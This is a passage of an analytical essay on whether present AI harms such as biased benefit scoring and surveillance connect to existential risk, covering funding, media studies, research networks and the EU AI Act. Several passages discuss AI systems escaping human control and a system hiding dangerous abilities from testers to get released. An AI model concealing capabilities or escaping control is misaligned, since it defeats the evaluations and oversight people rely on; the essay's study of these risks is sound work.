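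The scenario is more persuasive about how a disaster could spread than about why it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But societies recovered from that disruption, and the same connections also carried vaccines and aid. To show that a collapse would be permanent, she would need to explain why survivors could not rebuild over the following centuries.

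Her example also depends on far more than today's harms. Under her hypothesis, a fairly small disturbance can trigger the collapse of a fragile society, but the trigger in her example is an attack on three continents at once. The example also assumes AI that maintains and improves itself, and laboratories with little expertise that use AI to create deadlier pathogens. A defender of the decisive hypothesis could argue that these abilities are dangerous on their own.

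The harm most like the welfare claimant's plays the smallest part in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Surveillance and discriminatory profiling appear in the background under rights infringement, but the events after the blackout depend mostly on cyberattacks, unstable markets and disinformation. She notes that not every social or ethical risk has existential implications. Her argument therefore gives people concerned about extinction a reason to work on power grid security, but it does not show that each unfair loan refusal makes humanity's collapse more likely.

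Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects, let alone predict their combined result. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as an advantage because it gives researchers reason to look for thresholds and early warning signs. She leaves open how to set those thresholds, calculate how risks combine and tell when a disruption has become critical, and proposes computer simulations as a next step. She also says there is no inherent reason to consider her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but until someone has tested it, that claim mostly reflects how little anyone knows about either.

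Critch and Krueger described another gradual path in 2020. In their scenario, companies run entirely by AI replace those run by people, first perhaps in finance and manufacturing, later in mining and forestry. Eventually these companies can supply and trade with one another without any humans. People then have nothing to offer that the companies need, so they have no economic influence over how much the companies pollute or which resources they use. This catastrophe would build slowly, as Kasirzadeh's does, but it would end with people unable to stop a powerful group of AI systems. Slow disruption and loss of control could therefore be stages of the same disaster.

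### Current AI as a risk factor

Present harms could affect humanity's chances of survival even if they never cause a collapse themselves. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrow Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example. The war itself might not threaten humanity's existence, but it could lead countries to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

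Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several paths from existing AI to dangers that people already worry about:

- Competition over AI increases tension between nuclear powers and makes a first strike more likely.
- Social media algorithms spread false information, so fewer people follow health advice during a deadly pandemic.
- The same algorithms make it harder for voters to agree on what to do about climate change.
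- Companies in a race become used to neglecting safety, and still neglect it when they build much more capable AI.
- AI surveillance helps a repressive government to stay in power permanently.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* is sceptical about superintelligence, but argues that a flawed system able to launch nuclear missiles could kill millions without being intelligent. The essay considers such accidents more likely with an unintelligent system than with an intelligent one.

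Surveillance is the closest link between existential risk and the protection of people subject to automated decisions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research that found AI surveillance in every major region, in advanced democracies as well as autocracies, and report that Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments. A woman whom face recognition wrongly identifies as a thief needs a court that can overrule the police. The same court might also help stop a government from using those cameras to find every dissident. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, so some protections for individuals could help prevent one.

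The evidence is much stronger for the beginning of each path than for its end. False claims about vaccines spread on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is hard to know how many would have spread without recommendation algorithms, and harder still to know how much those algorithms would change the chance of extinction in a future pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate any of these probabilities, and they largely leave out the ways AI could reduce existential risk, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines.

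"Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor" roughly ranks the ways AI could contribute to existential risk, using a diagram of the paths between them. Tension between states affects five of the paper's six sources of existential risk, while surveillance of citizens affects only the risk of a permanent repressive regime, so the paper tentatively treats surveillance as less important. It describes such conclusions as highly uncertain, and counting paths is a weak method because one strong path could matter more than five weak ones. For example, the paper estimates that the energy used to train a language model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide. That does contribute to climate change, but the world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year.

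### How a small change in resilience can triple a risk

Some simple arithmetic shows why a risk factor could still be important. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a severe global shock, such as a pandemic or a major war, and that civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of never recovering from such a shock. The yearly chance of an existential catastrophe is then

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent.

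Now suppose that AI has weakened the institutions that would organise the recovery. People no longer believe official warnings, for example, and governments no longer trust one another enough to share food. If the chance of never recovering rises to 3 per cent, the calculation becomes

0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, or 0.06 per cent.

The yearly risk has tripled, although shocks are no more frequent and no AI system has gained a dangerous new ability. If the yearly figures stayed constant and the years were independent, the risk over a century would rise from about 2 per cent to almost 6 per cent.

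These figures are all invented, and the recovery figure is the hardest to replace with a real one. Human societies have survived terrible wars and plagues, but there is no record of global collapses from which to estimate how often humanity fails to recover. There is also no measure for converting a fall in public trust into an increase from 1 to 3 per cent. The example shows how large the effect of such an increase would be, but provides no evidence that one is occurring.

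It also assumes that AI leaves the chance of a shock unchanged. If better forecasts and diplomacy halved that chance to 1 per cent, the yearly risk would be 0.03 per cent, one and a half times the original figure. If AI-assisted weapons doubled it to 4 per cent, the yearly risk would be 0.12 per cent, six times the original figure. A realistic estimate would have to include both AI's benefits and its harms, and allow for shocks that damage the institutions needed after the next shock.

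### What people can learn from present systems

Work on present harms could help prevent an existential catastrophe even if those harms don't contribute to one. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) say it is a mistake to treat the two subjects as disconnected. They argue that research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect what happens later. They also argue that people who deal with immediate problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who think further ahead.

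*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, asks why anyone should expect society to manage the risks of future AI if it will not deal with existing ones. This doubt is reasonable about governments' competence, but less so about their motives. Politicians may neglect welfare claimants because few voters are affected, whereas a danger to everyone could get a quicker response. Critch and Krueger give CFCs as an encouraging example. Scientists discovered in 1973 that these gases were damaging the ozone layer, and countries agreed to ban their production 14 years later.

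Audits could help address both present harms and existential risk. Brauner and Chan write that auditors have already exposed bias in face recognition and could later catch systems that copy themselves or undermine human control. Kasirzadeh gives the example of research that computer scientists did to make models easier to interpret, so that they could detect unfairness and other social harms. She regards later efforts to understand the internal workings of advanced models as a development of that work.

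Incident reports can help in the same way. Companies can learn from incidents that harm no identifiable patient, as OpenAI did when it added an alarm after the Medicare break-in. A new Illinois law will require large AI companies to file such reports from January 2027, according to an article carried by the advocacy group Encode. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also requires independent audits. Officials who spend years reading these reports should get better at recognising which ones matter.

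Institutions may not have years to adapt, however. The Centre for Future Generations warns that if AI speeds up its own development, new rules could become obsolete within months of taking effect. The ban on CFCs took 14 years, but the chemistry of the problem stayed the same throughout. Regulators who learn to supervise one generation of AI might find that the next works quite differently.

### Where lessons from present systems could fail

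Even with plenty of time, what people learn from one kind of system may not apply to another. Critch and Krueger summarised the relationship between safety, ethics and existential safety in three claims:

1. The AI systems in use in 2020 did not present existential risks, because their abilities and uses were too limited.
2. Those systems did present safety problems, and some solutions could later help with existential safety if they still work for more powerful AI.
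3. They also presented ethical problems, such as unfairness, which could become matters of existential safety if AI gained much more influence over the world.

Their second claim comes with a warning that a safety method that works on present systems but not on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. Developers might then release a dangerous model they would have held back if they had known their tests were unreliable. It is therefore important to study which methods will keep working as systems become more powerful.

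The third claim gives a limited reason to cooperate with AI ethics. Critch and Krueger compare AI to human institutions, which can endanger the public if nobody governs them ethically and carefully. A government that had learned to demand explanations from its welfare agency might also demand them from a company with enormous influence over the world's economy. Demanding explanations would be useful practice in holding power to account, but it is not a technical method for keeping an AI system under control.

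An audit that finds no serious mistakes could create a false sense of security. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen decisions by a fraud program and finds no serious mistakes. By a standard statistical rule, she can be 95 per cent confident that the program makes serious mistakes in fewer than about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, of its decisions. If it decides a million claims, it may still make up to about 1,000 serious mistakes. The agency therefore needs a good appeals process, which might make the program acceptable.

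Now suppose that another system has an equally good record, but a serious mistake would mean that it permanently escaped human control. If the chance of escape were one in 1,000 each time it had an opportunity, and it had 1,000 independent opportunities, the chance of at least one escape would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The test result that, together with appeals, justified using the fraud program would be far from good enough for a system that could escape. No appeal could correct the escape, and there would be no second attempt in which to apply what people had learned from it.

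The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the test. Critch and Krueger describe two ways in which tests could fail to reveal a system's abilities. Developers might reject every version that showed a dangerous ability, which would favour versions whose abilities the tests missed, as happened with Ofria's simulated organisms. Or a system able to plan and to reason about people might work out that hiding an ability would help it get released. Neither would happen with the fraud program, which gives the same claimant the same score whether or not an auditor is watching. Experience with such programs therefore does little to prepare an auditor for a system that might deceive her.

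A system can also become dangerous after it has passed its tests. Critch and Krueger give the example of a system whose users interact with it in ways its developers did not control. In another example, the AI stays the same, but a war between humans leaves them less able to survive its effects. The second example connects existential safety with Kasirzadeh's argument, because how dangerous a system is depends partly on the strength of human institutions.

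Researchers disagree about how far careful organisations can prevent rare disasters. Critch and Krueger cite Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, but also studies of organisations that have managed hazardous systems for decades without an incident. These studies give some hope that people could learn to run dangerous technology safely without first suffering a catastrophe. However, people who run a hazardous plant usually know what it can do, whereas an AI system may have capabilities its operators don't know about and may mislead those who inspect it.

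### Which connections justify joint work

The case for working together is strongest where the same companies and models are responsible for both kinds of harm. The same frontier model may advise a doctor and run an agent with internet access. One auditor could have access to the model to check for both kinds of harm, and one public office could collect reports of both harmed patients and break-ins by agents. Requiring companies to disclose what went wrong would make both harder to hide. This work applies lessons from present systems and addresses weak accountability without assuming that unfairness leads to extinction.

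The two communities could cooperate without agreeing about which danger matters most. The paper *Bridging the gap* proposes using the legal idea of an “incompletely theorized agreement”, in which people accept a practical measure for different reasons. For example, a disability charity and a researcher worried about extinction could both support a duty to report incidents. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, similarly suggests that the two sides cooperate on policy, technical research and the professional norms of AI developers.

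The accumulation argument justifies joint work on a narrower range of problems. Secure power grids, reliable public information and legal limits on surveillance would help people now and could make it easier to survive a later shock. They would be worth having even if Kasirzadeh is wrong. She recommends that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do, while a central authority oversees the most advanced AI. Fairness in lending or hiring matters to applicants regardless, but it belongs to this joint work only if someone can show how it affects society's resilience.

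When one of the systems is a simple scoring program, the similarity between proxies is only an analogy. It can help students see why a good average score does not guarantee a good result, but it does not show that methods from one field will solve the other's problems. The comparison between a benefits agency rushing to save money and two countries racing to build advanced AI is also an analogy, because a court that can stop the agency has no power over the race.

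Even joint audits would need different tests and standards for each kind of risk. A program that treats claimants fairly and offers good appeals may be safe enough for a welfare agency. Before developers give a much more capable agent access to important computer systems, they also need evidence of how it behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested.

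## Whether attention to one kind of risk comes at the expense of the other

Researchers working on the two kinds of risk may compete for funding even when the same audit could serve both. Buolamwini argues that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important diverts resources and legislators' attention from people AI has already hurt. Some people who worry about extinction reply that resources should go where the stakes are highest. Both sides could therefore agree that resources are shifting but disagree about whether they should.

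### The distraction argument

Critics usually make this argument in a sentence or two of an interview. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attention, research money, skilled people and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction leads people to spend more of them on hypothetical future AI.
3. Some of what they spend would otherwise have gone to people whom AI harms now.
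4. Those people therefore get less help than they would have had.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because a minister who spends a day on extinction risk might otherwise have spent it on farm subsidies, in which case no benefit claimant loses anything. If the premise is true, the result is what *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* calls "deferred justice", in which fairness is postponed until someone has dealt with a speculative danger.

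Many critics add that the delay suits companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gathered such claims from the press and found four supposed effects of talk about extinction: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, regards the warnings as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk also encourages countries to compete to develop AI. Thorstad has made a similar case on his blog, and adds that politicians can use the subject to distract from their failure to deal with present problems.

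Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of risk. The executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside many academics, philanthropists and others who do not share their financial interests. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check these objections.

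The objections weaken the claims about hype and executives more than they weaken the three premises above, which could be true even if no company had ever mentioned extinction. For example, a foundation with a fixed budget for AI might move a grant from one subject to the other.

Concern about one danger may also increase concern about the other, as the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. Someone who learns that AI might escape human control may more readily believe that it can misjudge a benefit claim.

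### The priority argument

The argument on the other side also has three premises:

1. Other things being equal, people should spend limited resources where they save the most lives on average.
2. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great many lives.
3. Some available work on AI would reduce that probability enough to save more lives than the same resources could save elsewhere.

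It follows that this work should come first. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5 to 4.9 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, it saves

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000 expected lives.

This is an average: the programme has one chance in 1,000 of saving everybody, and otherwise it saves nobody. Now suppose it lowers the chance of extinction by only one in 100 million:

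8,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 80 expected lives.

If the programme costs $100 million, it saves a life for every $12.50 in the first case and for every $1.25 million in the second. A health charity that could save a life for $5,000 would save 20,000 people with the same money. To match it, the programme would have to lower the chance of extinction by 20,000 in 8 billion, or one in 400,000. Nobody knows how to measure a change that small, so nobody can check whether a real programme would save more lives than the charity.

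Including future generations makes the result larger but no easier to check. If 8 trillion more people would live in the future, even the cut of one in 100 million in extinction risk would save about 80,000 lives in expectation. If the future population is large enough, any reduction in that risk, however small, outweighs certain help for any number of people today. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, while others think it shows that the method fails for tiny probabilities.

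A defender can reply that ignorance is a poor reason to treat a probability as zero, and *Big bang, low bar* criticises the *Nature* editorial along these lines. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason for somebody to investigate the danger, but it doesn't show that a particular programme would reduce it or that everyone else should stop their own work.

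The size of a risk is also a poor guide to how much anyone can reduce it. An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent may have no idea whether another $100 million would lower it to 9 per cent or leave it unchanged. Some efforts could increase the danger, for instance if warnings about powerful AI persuaded more governments to race to build it. Defenders answer that the field is small, so promising work may still lack money. This is a better argument for the next few grants than for unlimited funding, because the best projects get funded first and later ones achieve less.

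A different objection concerns what people owe the worst off. The sum treats a small chance of saving everybody as interchangeable with certain help for a few, but a welfare agency could not keep money it owed a claimant on the ground that extinction research would save more expected lives. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related complaint on behalf of poorer countries, criticising wealthy groups in the global North for trying to minimise future suffering while remaining “ignorant of actual suffering”. It gives misinformation in Kenya as an example of harm already happening.

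Extinction would kill the poorest people too, so this objection is strongest against institutions that caused a harm or have a legal duty to prevent it. The priority argument is most plausible as advice to a philanthropist who has wronged nobody, because she is freer to choose. Even then, it depends on an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100,000, the difference between the two reductions in the example.

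### Whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

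Some participants read five headlines and short introductions that presented AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

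The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been due to chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

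One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). There was no such difference in the larger third experiment, where every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

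The study's title slightly overstates these results, which show no consistent distraction but do not rule out a small one. The experiments also measured how a few headlines affected people's answers immediately afterwards, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

Ratings also differ from budgets because a participant can give both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a foundation that spends its last $1 million on one cannot spend it on the other. Voters' worries may not change a minister's agenda either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that one risk simply distracts individuals from the other, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention unsettled. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas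 can make documented harms less visible. Their argument is compatible with the experimental results, which concern the public rather than institutions.

### News coverage and government agendas since 2023

Existential risk became a mainstream political subject in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to speak more freely about the dangers, and the statement on extinction followed at the end of that month.

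The share of news articles about AI that contained language about danger had already risen from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent after the release of ChatGPT the previous November, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). But much of this language was vague. Journalists wrote more often of “AI risks” without explaining which ones, so the increase cannot show that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of anything else.

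Two other studies separate the kinds of risk. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's release, while those about long-term risks increased less. The numbers were small, and a breakdown by affiliation included 11 articles on long-term risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 descriptions of negative impacts from English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, behind societal risks, legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and cognitive risks, and ahead of only environmental risks.

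These findings make it hard to claim that extinction risk dominates news coverage of AI. They are weaker evidence about whether it displaced coverage of present harms, which might have received even more attention without it. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls.

The evidence from governments is more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the most powerful models. At the British government's summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms. This is a reasonable way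 to divide the work if those processes get enough support, but it can also become an excuse for neglecting present harms.

A House of Lords committee concluded that fears about AI threatening human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Its examples were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Attention to these problems could also come at the expense of people subject to automated decisions, such as a claimant whose payment was wrongly stopped.

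In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. This is unusually direct evidence of a public body setting aside a concern of people subject to automated decisions. But the government presented the change mainly as a turn towards national security and crime, so concern about extinction was at most part of the reason.

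### Where the money has gone

Some of the best-known organisations working on present harms have received more funding since 2023. If work on existential risk were drawing money away from work on present harms, such organisations should have found it harder to raise funds. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two.

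A larger promise followed in November 2023, when ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. The programme also covers subjects such as education and culture, so only part of the money will help people challenge automated decisions.

Work on existential risk has wealthy supporters too. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of this work, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million within five months. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. Thorstad dates the gift to 2024, which is when the press examined it. Because the gift came before the surge of attention in 2023, it cannot be a result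 of that surge. There is also no sign that Buterin would otherwise have given the money to research on fairness.

These examples do not cover either field fully. They are evidence against the prediction that organisations working on present harms would soon lose their funding, but smaller organisations may struggle even while a few famous ones do well. A better test would follow individual funders with fixed AI budgets and record what each grant replaced. Company spending would be harder to compare, because one team may test the same model for both bias and dangerous abilities.

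### Isolation among researchers

Several studies have measured how separate the safety and ethics communities are. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 about AI safety or ethics. By their count, 44.6 per cent of these contained only safety keywords, 45.9 per cent only ethics keywords and 9.5 per cent both.

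Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1 per cent of links connected people in the same community, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected for groups of this size if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. The two communities were also harder to connect through chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random.

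The separation is real, but the headline figure probably exaggerates it. Of the authors in the network, 51 per cent had published on both subjects. If the count leaves out these mixed authors or assigns each to one side, the study's percentages for safety authors, ethics authors and all authors together are exactly consistent. Either method would make the field look more divided than it is.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connections depend on very few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the community labels were shuffled at random. Most of this concentration therefore comes from how scientists generally collaborate, in that a few people have many co-authors.

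Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers say about the other field. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, many from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions, and the other for how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. The scores sorted the 3,536 papers with available full texts into four groups:

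| Way of engaging | What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| **Disengagement** | Stays within its own field | 3,373 |
| **Compartmentalised coexistence** | Includes both sets of concerns without discussing the conflict | 72 |
| **Critical bridging** | Discusses the disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 |
| **Radical confrontation** | Rejects the other field's view of the problem | 32 |

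Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 1.48 per cent of them were. The public quarrel is therefore not typical of what researchers write.

“Disengagement” also implies more hostility than the scores can show. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper on how image software handles blurred photographs gets the same low scores because the subject never comes up. The researchers also checked the model's classification of 272 papers by hand, and at first agreed with it only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure is not a fully independent check.

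The study is more useful for showing what the two fields share. Both want explanations of AI decisions that people can understand, tests that measure what they are meant to measure, and better governance, and both study how to learn what people value. By contrast, about a fifth of disengaged papers dealt with making systems technically robust, for example against attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers did.

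This gap could cause practical problems, because a safeguard designed for one purpose can undermine another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic speech from language models made the models biased against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would have counted the change as an improvement. In such a case, pursuing one aim harms the other even if work on both is well funded.

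Their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, gives another reason to doubt that work on extinction has displaced all other safety research. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in “undesirable behaviour”, the smallest of the review's eight groups of risks. But the review excluded work specific to one narrow application, which could rule out a study of a particular country's benefits software. It is therefore better evidence of how much safety research concerns extinction than of how much attention benefit claimants get.

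None of these studies measures competition. Groups that never write papers together aren't necessarily competing for money, and even frequent collaborators may apply for the same grant. Isolation can lead each side to waste effort on problems the other has already solved, whereas competition deprives one side of something it would otherwise have had. Showing competition requires evidence about money, jobs or decisions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study, although they think it may be among the main causes of the hostility.

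### Whether companies use either vocabulary to avoid regulation

Warnings about extinction plausibly serve the interests of AI companies. An executive who says his product might end the world makes it sound powerful and presents himself as the person to consult about it. Lawmakers who are thinking about a future superintelligence may ask fewer questions about how his current product treats job applicants. According to TIME, OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The following year its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called for international regulation of far more powerful AI.

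But rules aimed at extreme risks can also cost companies money. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the Californian bill SB 1047, which Thorstad describes as aimed largely at hypothetical existential risks. Their opposition suggests that fear of extinction does not reliably protect the industry.

Companies can also cite present harms to avoid rules about future ones. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserved full attention and criticised speculation about what AI might do later. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, similarly contrasted immediate risks with doomsday scenarios. Both men may have been sincere, but their position would have spared their companies any rules based on more distant dangers.

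Critics use "ethics washing" to mean publishing principles about fairness to make binding law seem unnecessary, and "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. In both cases, a company gets credit for concern without accepting an enforceable duty.

A company's choice of words is weak evidence of its intentions. Its response to specific proposals is better evidence, such as whether it supports independent audits, publishes the results and accepts penalties for breaking the rules. Even proof of a selfish motive would not settle whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from warning about real dangers as well as exaggerated ones.

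### Attempts to settle the quarrel

In 2018 Baum described a dispute between “presentists”, who wanted attention for existing AI, and “futurists”, who wanted it for much more advanced systems. He thought this was the wrong distinction, and that a more important one separates people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from those who want it to benefit society, whom he called “societalists”. Presentists and futurists can both be societalists, and both gain when more AI researchers care about the effects of their work.

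Baum also advised the futurists that it will often make sense to emphasise existing AI, even when they aim to influence later systems, because researchers and politicians are more interested in it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners against extinction may depend on the public's concern about present harms more than they weaken it. A drawback of Baum's advice is that a law people support because of job losses may do nothing to keep a dangerous system under control.

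In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend separating the assessment of particular risks, such as how likely an AI system is to escape control, from the politics of risk, such as who benefits when ministers talk about that possibility. Someone can believe that companies exploit the fear of extinction and still consider extinction a serious possibility. Sætra and Danaher accept that people will keep disagreeing about probabilities, but they warn that if the two camps cannot discuss risk properly, society may manage neither kind of risk.

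Neither proposal removes the need to choose. A foundation with $1 million left may have to decide between legal help for claimants and research on controlling AI agents, even if the two applicants are on good terms. It can state what it thinks each project would achieve, how confident it is, and what it would have funded instead. Applicants could then dispute those judgements, and researchers would have the records they need to find out whether one kind of work is displacing the other.

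## Where laws and public institutions draw the line

Many governments have made separate rules for the two kinds of risk, but the European Union put both sets into one law, the AI Act of 2024. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated text of the law, gives the Act's purpose as promoting trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Because that purpose includes rights as well as safety, the Act can protect a benefits claimant whose payment is stopped, whether or not the stopped payment counts as a safety problem.

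### The EU's rules for uses and for models

The AI Act regulates some systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications, scoring borrowers, and deciding whether someone gets, keeps or must repay public benefits. The company that supplies such a system (the provider) must check the system's data for bias, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The bank or welfare agency that uses it (the deployer) must assign competent staff to oversee it and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them. A public agency must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system.

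A provider can avoid most of these duties if its system does only a narrow procedural task. It still has to register the system in an EU database, a duty that lawmakers considered removing but kept, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals, so the seller of a program that scores people for fraud could not avoid the rules by saying it only prepares files for investigators.

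Other parts of the Act cover general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers must give technical information to companies that build on their models. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

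Systemic risk, as the EU AI Act defines it, is broader than existential risk. It covers serious, potentially widespread effects of the most capable AI models on public health, security, fundamental rights or society. A July 2025 code of practice lists four such risks for developers to examine in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Unfair treatment is not one of the four, but it could count as a systemic risk under the Act if it were widespread enough.

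The right to an explanation is one of the rules on how AI is used. Article 86 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*) lets people ask the deployer what part the AI system played and what “the main elements of the decision” were. The decision only has to be based on the system's output, so the right can apply even when an official was involved, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that explanations should be good enough for people to challenge a decision.

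Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, but Robodebt's software applied an averaging rule that people had written. Its victims would have had to rely on data protection law or ordinary administrative law.

### How the two timetables came apart

The original timetable would have let regulators enforce the rules for models and for most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the duties for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up their regulators.

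The rules for models were not delayed. They have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) explains. As of December 2026, the European Commission can therefore fine a developer that fails to test a powerful new model, but no regulator can yet fine a company under the Act for selling a welfare agency a biased benefits program.

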